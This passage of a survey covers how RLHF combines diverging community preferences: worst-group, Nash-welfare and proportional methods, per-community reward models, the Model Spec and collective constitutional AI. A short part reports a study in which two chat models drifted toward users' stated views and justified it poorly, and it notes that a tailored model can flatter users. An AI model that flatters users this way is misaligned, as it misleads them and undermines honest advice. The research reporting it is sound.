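4. Compare the reward model's predictions with each community's choices, without letting errors of opposite sign cancel. Report the worst result as well as the micro and macro averages. Allow for chance, because with 30 judges per pair even a perfect prediction of a 50/50 split would appear to be wrong by about 7 percentage points on average.
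5. Fit a separate reward model to each community's comparisons in the original training data, where there are enough of them. List the pairs of answers that all these models rank one way and the pooled model ranks the other way. Then have every community compare those answers directly, since a separate model can be wrong too.
6. Repeat any important finding with new people and new prompts before changing the model.

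## Can one shared model treat communities more fairly?

A developer may have to keep a single policy even after an audit finds that the model serves one community badly, for instance because the model has no information about who is asking. The developer can still change how training combines people's preferences. Different methods favour different answers, so choosing a method also means deciding what counts as fair.

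### One example, four rules

Suppose that 80% of people belong to community 1 and 20% to community 2, and that they get these utilities from four answers:

| | Community 1 (80%) | Community 2 (20%) | Average utility | Nash welfare per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| A 80% of the time, D 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

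Answer A has the highest average utility, and C is best for the worse-off community. B has the highest Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities. (The table shows the geometric mean, which ranks the answers in the same order.) The last row is proportional randomisation, in which the policy gives each community's favourite answer with probability equal to that community's share of the population. Mixing answers would not improve the result under any of the other three rules.

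Under average utility, one person's gain offsets another's equal loss, which allows community 2 to get nothing. The worst-group rule puts the worse-off community first, however much the other loses. It also ignores community size, so it would select C even if community 2 were 1% of the population.

Nash welfare compares options by the percentage change in each person's utility. Moving from C to B raises community 1's utility by 42% and halves community 2's, but B has higher Nash welfare because community 1 has four times as many members. If the two communities were weighted equally regardless of size, C would score higher.

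Proportional randomisation guarantees that each community gets its favourite answer some of the time, even if this benefits no one. Here, both communities would be better off if the policy always gave B.

### The missing zero

The example assumes the utilities are known, but comparisons reveal only the differences between a person's utilities. Adding 1 to all of community 2's utilities changes none of its choices, but it makes the worst-group rule select A instead of C and Nash welfare select A instead of B. Average utility still selects A, because every answer's average rises by the same 0.2.

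Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove this in general in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Under weak conditions, a rule for combining people's utilities must be a weighted sum if it has to rank answers the same way for every set of utilities that fits the comparisons. This excludes both the worst-group rule and Nash welfare. Shirali and colleagues recommend equal weights, but acknowledge that the choice is a social question and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

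A developer can avoid the problem by measuring each community's gain over some baseline, since any added constant then cancels out. But the choice of baseline affects the result. If the baseline is a reference model that gives all four answers equally often, the worst-group rule gives C 75% of the time and B otherwise, instead of always giving C.

Average utility needs an assumption too, which is that one unit means the same on everyone's scale. As noted earlier, comparisons can't establish this.

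### Why one comparison per person is not enough

In an earlier example, half of the users valued answers A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half valued them at −2, 0 and 2. Every pair split 50/50, just as it would if all users were indifferent. A worst-group rule should choose B when users are divided this way, because A and C each leave half of them at −2. If all users are indifferent, the three answers are equally good. Halpern and colleagues point out that a single comparison from each person can't distinguish such cases, however many people take part.

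Two comparisons from each person can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. If everyone chooses between A and B and then between B and C, 25% of the indifferent population will pick A and then B. In the divided population about 40% will, because people who like A best also tend to prefer B to C. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the full mix of types of people under mild conditions, and a developer could then optimise any welfare rule. For rules other than a weighted sum, the developer would still have to supply a common zero point for everyone's utility.

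Maximizing average utility also requires more data. As described earlier, no algorithm can always rank answers by average utility from anonymous comparisons, and Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any choice model in which probabilities change smoothly with utility. Standard training follows the Borda count instead. In one of their examples, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average utility, but standard training ranks medium first.

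The Borda ranking also depends on which alternatives each answer is compared with. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. In 306 of them (20%), changing how often each option appears in the comparisons could change the ranking, and in 136 it could change the winner.

### Consistency against efficiency

Shirali and colleagues then ask how much a developer must know about the annotators to find the policy with the highest average utility. They focus on direct methods like DPO, which don't train a separate reward model.

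Pooling people who disagree shrinks the gaps between scores, as shown earlier. A developer can approximately correct for this with only a little extra information. If the data contain pairs of choices that the same person made, the developer can estimate how much people differ and stretch the gaps accordingly. In a synthetic test with three types of user, this correction moved the policy away from the middling answers that ordinary DPO favoured and towards those with the highest average utility.

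An exact solution is possible with much richer data, in which one person of each type judges every pair of answers. Shirali and colleagues train only on the pairs where all types agree. This works because people's choices are partly random, so types with different preferences sometimes choose the same answer. Suppose three types value y over z by 2, −1 and 0.5. The chance that all three choose y is 0.881 × 0.269 × 0.622, or 14.7%, and the chance that all three choose z is 3.3%. The ratio is 4.5, and its logarithm is 1.5, the sum of the three gaps. Dividing by three gives the average gap of 0.5, so the unanimous choices are enough to recover it.

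Keeping only the unanimous pairs discards 82% of the pairs in this example. With ten types who are all indifferent, only 0.2% of pairs would produce a unanimous choice. Shirali and colleagues prove that any consistent direct method, meaning one that reaches the right policy as data accumulate, must discard every pair on which the types disagree. The proof assumes that there are more than three types, that their choices follow Bradley-Terry models, and that the loss depends on the answers only through the policy and the reference model.

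The researchers tested the unanimous method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The share of test pairs ranked in line with average utility rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for the trained policy and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model. But the researchers redrew the simulated choices for each pair until all three types agreed. Real annotators would not agree so readily, so the test leaves out the method's main drawback.

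The practical alternative is to average separate reward models, as described earlier, and use the average to relabel the data. With enough data from each type, this method reaches the right policy and uses every comparison. It requires more training and storage, and the developer has to know which type each person belongs to.

### Raising the worst-off community

MaxMin-RLHF, from Chakraborty and colleagues, also starts with separate reward models but combines them by the worst-group rule. It looks for the policy π that maximises

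min_g E[r_g(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_g is community g's reward and the minimum is taken over communities. The researchers proposed it in response to their theorem on how far a single reward model can fall short, discussed earlier.

The method requires the number of communities and a record of which choices came from the same person, but not each person's community. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes their choices most probable, refits each reward model to its annotators' choices, and repeats until the assignments settle. Policy training then updates the policy to raise the average reward of whichever community currently has the lowest, which may change as the policy does.

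In a test with Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 played annotators from pairs of groups with opposite preferences, with 30 training users in each group. After four rounds, the method had sorted every user correctly. The following table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preference, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's. The groups are those from the earlier experiment, who want answers for an elementary school student or for a PhD student:

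| Training | Elementary group | PhD group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, groups 2:1 | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, groups 6:1 | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF served both groups better than the original model did, while the models trained on skewed data failed the smaller group. But it learned its reward models from evenly divided groups, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row. It beat that row by 8 points for the PhD group, but by only 2 to 3 points for the corresponding group in two other pairs. Each win rate comes from about 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points, so these leads could be chance. The test does show that the method can find sharply opposed groups of simulated users. Real annotators would be harder to sort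 because they differ much more within groups than between them.

### A simulation of preference averaging

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) also compares one reward model with separate ones. The researchers programmed 60 artificial raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred answers of 20 to 35 words, another preferred 60 to 90 words, and the third preferred technical answers of 40 to 60 words. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. An algorithm sorted the raters into three clusters, and the researchers fitted a simple reward model to each cluster.

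| Group | One reward model | Separate reward models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best and worst group fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that averaging lets the majority dominate. However, all three groups had 20 raters, so none outnumbered the others. The single reward model was less accurate than a coin flip overall, which suggests it fitted the data badly. With separate models, the "majority" became the group with the lowest accuracy.

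The improvement is also to be expected, since the programmed groups wanted incompatible lengths and each separate model could learn one. The researchers describe their aim as diagnostic and did not train a policy, so their results don't show whether one shared policy would treat the groups more fairly, or how the method would work with people.

### Communities with little data

A separate reward model needs enough comparisons from its community to estimate what that community wants. If the estimate is poor, trying to help the worst-off community doesn't work well. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment from *MaxMin-RLHF* while shrinking the minority that wanted short reviews. The smaller the minority, the worse MaxMin-RLHF served it, and the two groups came close to parity only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

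SharedRep-RLHF keeps the same worst-group objective but lets communities share part of the reward model. The reward is a weighted sum of a few features learned from everyone's comparisons, and only the weights differ between communities. If both communities value correct answers, for example, the larger one's data help the model recognise correctness, and the smaller one's data only have to show how much that community values it. Policy training subtracts a penalty for uncertainty in the rewards, then improves the result for the worst-off community.

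Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the developer knows which community each annotator belongs to, though they suggest that clustering could replace this knowledge. They tested the method on simulated groups. For film reviews, the majority wanted short ones and the minority wanted mostly positive ones. For maths problems, the majority cared mostly about brevity and the minority about guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score:

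| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Policies trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for maths. Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In maths, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, perhaps because a separate model could then learn details that the shared features missed. MaxMin-RLHF also scored higher with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

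The theory behind the method is less convincing. Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks for every community as the whole dataset grows. This cannot hold in general, because a million comparisons from one community don't show how a community that supplied only one comparison weighs the shared features. They also estimate that the data needed to identify the worst-off community can grow with the fourth power as the communities become harder to tell apart. But their calculation identifies that community by how spread out its target policy is, which isn't reliable because adding a constant to a community's rewards changes how well off it appears without changing its target policy.

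Mukherjee and colleagues note that comparisons leave a constant undetermined in each community's rewards, so their method also lacks a zero point. They set one by assuming that rewards are weighted sums of known features. This makes the calculation well defined, but it doesn't prove that two communities with the same score are equally well served.

### Answering in proportion

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, object that a tiny majority can determine every answer. If 51% of people prefer answer A to answer B, both RLHF without a KL penalty and Nash learning always give A. They want the policy to give each answer about as often as people rank it first.

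Pairwise comparisons don't reveal how many people rank an answer first, but they do set a limit. Everyone who ranks y first prefers it to every other answer, so their share can't exceed y's lowest win rate, u(y). The method uses these limits as if they were the shares:

π(y) = u(y) / Σ_z u(z), where u(y) = min_{z ≠ y} p(y ≻ z)

It needs no information about annotators, not even which choices came from the same person. With two answers, it exactly matches the share of preferences for each, so if the split is 51/49 in favor of A, it produces A 51% of the time.

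If people always choose the answer with the higher utility, A in the first example wins 80% of its comparisons with each of the other three answers, while B, C and D each have a lowest win rate of 20%. These limits add up to 1.4, so the policy gives A 57% of the time and each of the others 14%. Nobody ranks B first, but the comparisons would look the same if 20% of people did.

The method guarantees every answer at least 1/Σu of the share of people who rank it first. In the example, 1/Σu is 71%, and A and D each get exactly 71% of their first-choice share. The guarantee weakens when there are many plausible answers. If there were 100 answers, each with a lowest win rate of at least 5%, the limits would add up to at least 5, and the guarantee would be at most 20%.

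Paraphrases also distort the result. If we add a paraphrase of D that everyone ranks next to D, and people are evenly divided over which wording is better, the two versions together get 25% instead of the 14% that D gets alone. A community could therefore gain influence because the model happens to phrase that community's favourite answer in several ways.

Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both guarantee such proportionality and always choose a Condorcet winner. Their method has a setting that shifts the policy gradually from the first aim to the second. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the most proportional version beat a random choice of film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for both RLHF and Nash learning. But it gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share on average, while the other two methods gave some people's favourite no chance. Groups that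 misreported their rankings raised their favourite's probability by only about 0.1 percentage points on average under Kim and colleagues' method, compared with 5.5 under RLHF and 1.7 under Nash learning.

The advantage almost disappeared in language models. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B on the simulated choices of two groups for each of three kinds of disagreement. Their measure is the lowest ratio between an answer type's frequency and its supporters' share, so 1 is perfectly proportional:

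| Disagreement about | Most proportional version | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Informativeness | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Style | 0.75 | 0.80 |

This isn't surprising, since DPO's KL penalty can already make a policy roughly proportional, as in the earlier 60/40 example with β = 1. The new method also takes more work than DPO because it has to estimate the lowest win rates before it trains the policy.

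Randomising has another drawback that these tests don't measure. A proportional policy can give any individual the other community's favourite answer. This may not matter for a question about style, but someone who asks only once about a medical treatment or a religious rule may get an answer they would never accept.

### Majorities and lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback also produces a policy that may randomise, but for a different reason. It treats training as a game between two policies, each trying to give the answer that people prefer:

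max_π min_π′ P(an answer from π beats an answer from π′)

The developer trains a preference model, which predicts which of two answers people would choose, instead of a reward model. In one version, the policy generates several answers to a prompt, the preference model compares every pair, and training favours the answers that win most often. Comparing ten answers this way takes 45 predictions, whereas a reward model needs ten scores. The method requires no information about annotators.

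Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that this game leads to the maximal lottery described earlier, even if indifferent people pick at random. To test it, they trained Gemma 2 2B to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. Two fifths of the population ranked red first, then green, then blue. The rest ranked blue first, then red, then green. RLHF nearly always answered red, which has the highest Borda score, while the lottery method nearly always answered blue, the majority's favourite. When they removed green, RLHF switched to blue and the lottery method still answered blue. With three equal groups whose preferences formed a cycle, the lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled arbitrarily on one.

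These results match the theory, but the test used only one prompt and three one-word answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also question whether choices between two texts reveal what people really prefer, and note that an answer suitable for a comedy show may be wrong at work.

The word "lottery" can also make Nash learning sound fairer to minorities than it is. Nash learning builds in majority rule, because its policy randomises only when no answer beats all the others. In the first example, A beats every rival by 80 to 20, so the policy always gives A and community 2 gets nothing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* measures such losses with a separate distortion for each community, relative to that community's own best fixed policy. Under Nash learning, the distortion is 1 for community 1 and infinite for community 2. A policy that always gave C would have a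 distortion of 1.7 for both.

### Scores with a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning can make a shared policy more cautious as well as reveal hidden conflict. Training adjusts each answer's range of scores so that a random score from the chosen answer's range tends to exceed one from the rejected answer's. The developer needs no information about annotators, and the extra outputs add little computation.

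Suppose one answer's scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and another's have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, people would choose the first answer about 60% of the time, and an ordinary policy would favour it. A cautious developer could instead rank answers by their 10th percentile, the value that 90% of an answer's scores exceed. This is −1.6 for the first answer and −0.1 for the second, so the policy would favour the second.

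Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's HH data, which mix judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The model wasn't told which objective applied, but it became less certain about answers where the two conflicted. Ranking answers cautiously also made the reward model much less likely to prefer harmful answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

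However, differences between two objectives are not the same as differences between two communities. No change to the loss function would let the method distinguish the two populations described earlier. Their anonymous comparisons are identical, so it would learn the same ranges for both, although only one contains a minority with opposite preferences. Choosing cautiously also puts avoiding an answer some people strongly dislike ahead of giving others an answer they love. That is sensible for instructions that could injure someone, but for advice on grief or faith it could leave every community with an inoffensive answer that helps very little.

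## Should communities have their own models, and what should stay common?

The methods in the last section all produce one policy that treats every user alike. Developers can instead build a policy that depends on who is asking. They can do this in several ways, which differ mainly in how much developers must know about their users.

### Ways to let behaviour vary

The simplest way to give each community its own model is to fit a reward model to that community's comparisons and train a policy on it. The communities' data never mix, so pooling can't reverse a preference they share. But each model learns from fewer comparisons. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a trade-off between bias, here the error from relying on other people's preferences, and variance, the error from having little data.

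Suppose 58% of a community prefer A to B, compared with 55% of a very large pool. Using the pooled figure for the community gives an error of 3 percentage points. An estimate from n of the community's own comparisons has a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 / n), which drops to 3 points only when n reaches about 270. If 70% of the community preferred A, 10 comparisons would be enough to give a more accurate estimate than the pooled figure. The annotator studies described earlier mostly found small differences between communities, so a small community could easily be worse off with its own model.

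With 270 comparisons, averaging the community's estimate with the pooled one lowers the typical error from 3 points to about 2. SharedRep-RLHF combines community and pooled data by using shared features and separate weights for each community, and Park and colleagues do much the same for each person. When individuals supply too little data, Park and colleagues sort them into clusters and fit a reward model to each cluster.

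Variational preference learning (VPL) doesn't require anyone's community. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder, a network that reads a few of a user's choices and outputs a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that stands for the user's type. The reward model then takes z as an extra input:

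P(y ≻ y′ | x, z) = σ(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z))

Training maximizes the probability of the user's recorded choices, with a KL penalty that keeps the distribution over z near a fixed starting point unless the choices justify moving it. The only extra information needed is which choices came from the same person. The developer trains one policy on many values of z, and the policy can adapt to new users after seeing some of their choices.

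The number of choices needed to identify a user's type depends on how much the types differ. Suppose 30% of users want the opposite of what the other 70% want, and everyone picks their own type's answer 80% of the time. Three choices in the minority's direction raise the probability that a user belongs to the minority from 30% to 96%. If users pick their own type's answer only 56% of the time, reaching 95% takes about 130 choices on average. That gap is about as large as the biggest ethnic difference Ali and colleagues report, so a few choices would reveal little about a user's ethnic group. They could reveal more about types defined by people's answers, which may differ more sharply.

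Poddar and colleagues report that VPL beat standard reward models and distributional preference learning by 10–25% on language data with conflicting preferences. They also had to correct for differences in reward scale, because the fitted rewards can be much larger for one user than another, which disrupts policy training.

A third approach needs no information about annotators at all. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, learns several reward models with weights α_j that sum to 1. The ensemble is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer y matches the share of people who do:

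Σ_j α_j 1[r_j(x, y) > r_j(x, y′)] = p(y ≻ y′ | x)

If 60% of people prefer A to B, the reward models that prefer A should have 60% of the ensemble's total weight. Each reward model produces its own policy, so some policies still follow the minority's preference. The ensemble can be small, because among 25 people drawn at random, the share who prefer A would typically be within 10 percentage points of the population's share.

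However, matching the population's split on every pair of answers doesn't guarantee that the reward models resemble real people. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50. An ensemble that gives equal weight to a reward model ranking them B, A, C and another ranking them C, A, B is perfectly calibrated, yet the first model favours B, which nobody ranks first. The method also treats a split caused by individuals answering inconsistently as lasting disagreement between people.

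Finally, a developer can train one model to follow instructions about whose values to apply. A religious school could ask for answers that respect its teachings, and a user could ask for blunt advice. The developer doesn't need to collect new preference data or guess who the user is, but this approach only helps people who know what to ask for. The model also has to apply the instruction correctly, and models predicted communities' preferences poorly in the Reddit test described earlier.

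### What each approach achieves

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims that people often group together as pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton pluralist model covers the reasonable positions, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping current access. A steerable model answers from a requested perspective, such as one that prioritizes people with limited mobility. A distributional model gives answers in the same proportions as the population, so if 50%, 30% and 20% of people hold the three positions, it gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

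| Approach | What the developer needs | Aim it mainly serves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reward model per community | Each annotator's and user's community | Steerable |
| VPL | Several choices from each person | Steerable |
| Pairwise calibrated rewards | The share of people preferring each answer | Distributional |
| Instructions | A request from the user or developer | Steerable, or Overton if the request is for several views |

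Steerability helps most when communities want different answers, because a model can be steered to a different target for each community. Presenting the range of views works without knowing who is asking, though some communities may object to such answers. Matching the population's distribution of answers is useful for predicting survey results but, like proportional randomisation, can give a user another community's answer. A developer could avoid this by letting users choose a policy from a calibrated ensemble, which would make the ensemble steerable.

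A model that meets one aim may not meet the others. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can respond strongly to a group's name while exaggerating how much the group differs from everyone else. Of the 29 studies in their review that were specific enough to classify, only four tested whether models cover the range of views, and none did so for a particular country or subgroup.

### What tailoring costs

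People belong to several communities at once, and splitting the data by every combination soon leaves too little for each group. Dividing Community Alignment's five countries by four age groups, two genders and five religions would produce 200 groups, with about 18 annotators in each. Wu and Bodhwani warn that data on women and data on young people can't substitute for data on young women. Inferring each user's type from their choices avoids these categories, but the developer then knows less about what the types represent.

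Tailoring by group can also turn a modest difference into a stereotype. Suppose 60% of one community and 45% of another prefer answer A to answer B. Giving everyone A would satisfy 60% of the first community and 45% of the second. Giving A to the first and B to the second would raise the second figure to 55%. But 40% of the first community and 45% of the second would get the answer they like less because of the group they belong to.

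The better a model predicts what a user likes, the more easily it can flatter them. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, observe that a model which agrees with every user reproduces the population's range of opinions without challenging anyone. Such a model could do well on a test of distributional pluralism. Vishwarupe and colleagues want assistants to acknowledge other reasonable views and to change position only for a reason such as new evidence, not because the user insists. In their small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both models tended to follow the user's view and justified the change poorly. Both models are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that people may disagree about which reasons count as principled.

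Tailoring can narrow what people learn even when the model never flatters them. A tailored version of the chatbot that helps students apply to college could mention the Pell Grant only to students it classifies as poor. This would suit most users better than a pooled version that rarely mentions the grant. But a poor student misclassified as rich would never be told about it, and would have no way of noticing the omission.

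Giving communities their own models can also harm outsiders. Conitzer and colleagues warn that ad hoc ways of combining feedback could lead to conflict between groups, or between the AI systems that represent them. Two communities may also care how each other's assistants behave, in which case letting each control its own can leave both worse off, as in Sen's paradox.

### Which target should prevail?

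The case for pooling is that each person should count equally. This is a utilitarian idea, and of the researchers discussed here, Shirali and colleagues come closest to it because they recommend maximising average utility with equal weights. The economist John Harsanyi gave a formal argument for it in 1955. If individuals and society both choose consistently under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Conitzer and colleagues add that drawing on a broad group is likely to make the result fairer, more accurate on questions of fact, and easier for people to accept.

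The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons, because it lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. Pooling can be defended against this objection when majorities shift from topic to topic, since a community that loses on one prompt may win on the next. This defense fails for a religious minority that loses every time religion comes up. Standard pooling also falls short of the utilitarian ideal, as shown earlier.

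Supporters of community self-rule would let each community decide how its own assistant behaves. Mishra's recommendation to build models for specific groups fits this view. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka argued that culture gives people the options they choose from, and that a state cannot be neutral between cultures because it has to use some language and keep some holidays. A shared model likewise needs a default tone and default assumptions about family life, which will suit some communities better than others.

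The main difficulty is deciding who speaks for the community. Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that group rights can strengthen the men who already dominate a group. Kymlicka defends protecting minorities from outside pressure but rejects group rules that restrict members' basic freedoms. Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist more sympathetic to self-rule, relies on the freedom to leave to protect members. Leaving is easy for an adult who can switch to another assistant, but much harder for a pupil whose school has chosen one.

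MaxMin-RLHF gives priority to the worst off, which Chakraborty and colleagues justify by appealing to egalitarian social choice. Rawls defended a related principle by arguing that people who didn't know which position in society they would occupy would want to protect themselves against the worst one. Harsanyi replied that they would maximise the average instead, since they could end up as anyone, and that Rawls's rule allows a tiny gain for the worst off to justify any loss to others. Applied to satisfaction, the rule also rewards communities that are hard to please. Rawls largely avoided this problem by applying his principle to basic institutions and to goods such as income, rather than to people's satisfaction with each decision. A developer could similarly give priority to communities that bad answers would seriously harm, whether or not they are the least satisfied.

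The remaining position is to set common limits and allow variation within them. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) argues for principles that people with different moral beliefs can all endorse. *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, proposes a three-tiered framework in which governments set restrictions that nobody can remove, companies add their own, and users tailor the rest. This requires agreement on far fewer questions than a fully shared policy does. But communities also disagree about which matters affect outsiders, and so about where the limits should lie. Somebody has to settle those disagreements by pooling preferences, protecting the worst off or following some other rule. This position therefore leaves fewer questions on which the other three conflict, but it doesn't choose between them. It is most appealing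 when the limits are few and the communities they bind can influence them.

### Fixed and adjustable behaviour in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, is a detailed example of shared limits. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to understand people's values well enough to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both sets of constraints.

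OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, explains how this works. Every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level prevails in a conflict:

| Part of the Spec | Examples | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard rules | No help with making a bomb | Only OpenAI |
| User-level defaults | Truthfulness and objectivity | Developers and users, by explicit instruction |
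| Guidelines | Tone and style | Developers and users, explicitly or through context |

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the October version with its predecessor and found the hierarchy and the red lines fundamentally unchanged. The red lines, which were already in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), rule out uses such as facilitating acts of violence. Controlling the side effects of the model's actions changed from a fixed rule to a default that users can explicitly override. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences.

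The distinction between explicit and implicit changes offers some protection against flattery. A model may pick up a user's tone from context, but OpenAI does not want the model's factual stance to drift that way. A user who wants a one-sided account has to ask for it. Under the October version, the model also should not treat its prediction of what a user would eventually decide as the user's decision. A user type inferred by VPL is such a prediction, so under the Spec it could guide an answer but not override what the user says.

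The Spec has no separate level for communities. A religious group or a town can shape the model's behaviour by building an application as a developer, or by having its members each write their own instructions. The October version asks the model to follow relevant social norms, which leaves room for local variation but could also lead a model to apply a majority's norms to a minority. According to Mowshowitz, the new text puts more emphasis on legal violations when it explains what the hard rules are for. Laws differ between countries, so even the hard rules may not apply in the same way everywhere.

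The Spec describes OpenAI's goals, and OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models don't yet fully meet them. A community that wants to know how a model treats its members still has to test the model.

### Principles that several opinion groups support

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried to let the public write the common principles. Anthropic trains its models partly by constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers against a written list of principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online deliberation platform, to submit 1,127 proposed principles and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals.

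Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, and it found two. The researchers then favoured statements with support in both. Polis measures this by estimating the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplying the shares. Suppose that one group contains 80% of participants and the other 20%:

| | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | All participants | Product of the two groups |
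| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement 1 | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Statement 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

A pooled vote ranks statement 1 first, but the product ranks statement 2 first because a small share of support in either group lowers the product. The measure works like Nash welfare with each group weighted equally, whatever its size. If both groups support one statement more than another, that statement always has the higher product. Pooled totals can reverse this shared preference because participants voted on only about 38 statements each, so different mixes of people judged different statements.

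Roughly half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. A model trained on it did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and showed less bias across nine social dimensions. These tests don't measure whether members of the two groups preferred its answers.

Two opinion groups also can't represent every community. A religious minority making up 3% of participants would probably fall inside one of them, and its objections would barely change the share of that group that agrees. And people can agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that different people apply the word "fairness" by different criteria. To find out how far the groups agree in practice, a developer could ask both to judge concrete answers that follow the chosen principles.

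### Who sets the common limits?

At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments gives final approval. OpenAI says it gathers public feedback and has made many changes in response. It also argues for keeping the hard rules few, because if a model used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, the company would become a judge of morality in general. But choosing the hard rules is also a moral judgment, and OpenAI makes it for users everywhere.

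Halpern and colleagues note that writing a constitution still requires pooling people's preferences, this time over principles, and that somebody has to decide what happens when the principles conflict. Conitzer and colleagues would start with everyone the system affects. Where asking them all is impractical, they suggest choosing a representative sample, as citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives.

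LaCroix argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) that alignment is a matter of governance: whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up. He argues that no design settles this permanently, so affected communities need continuing ways to contest the objectives and the tests. A single consultation gives them much less influence. Participants in Anthropic's exercise had no power to make the company use their constitution, and when it released Claude 3 in 2024, it had adopted one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.
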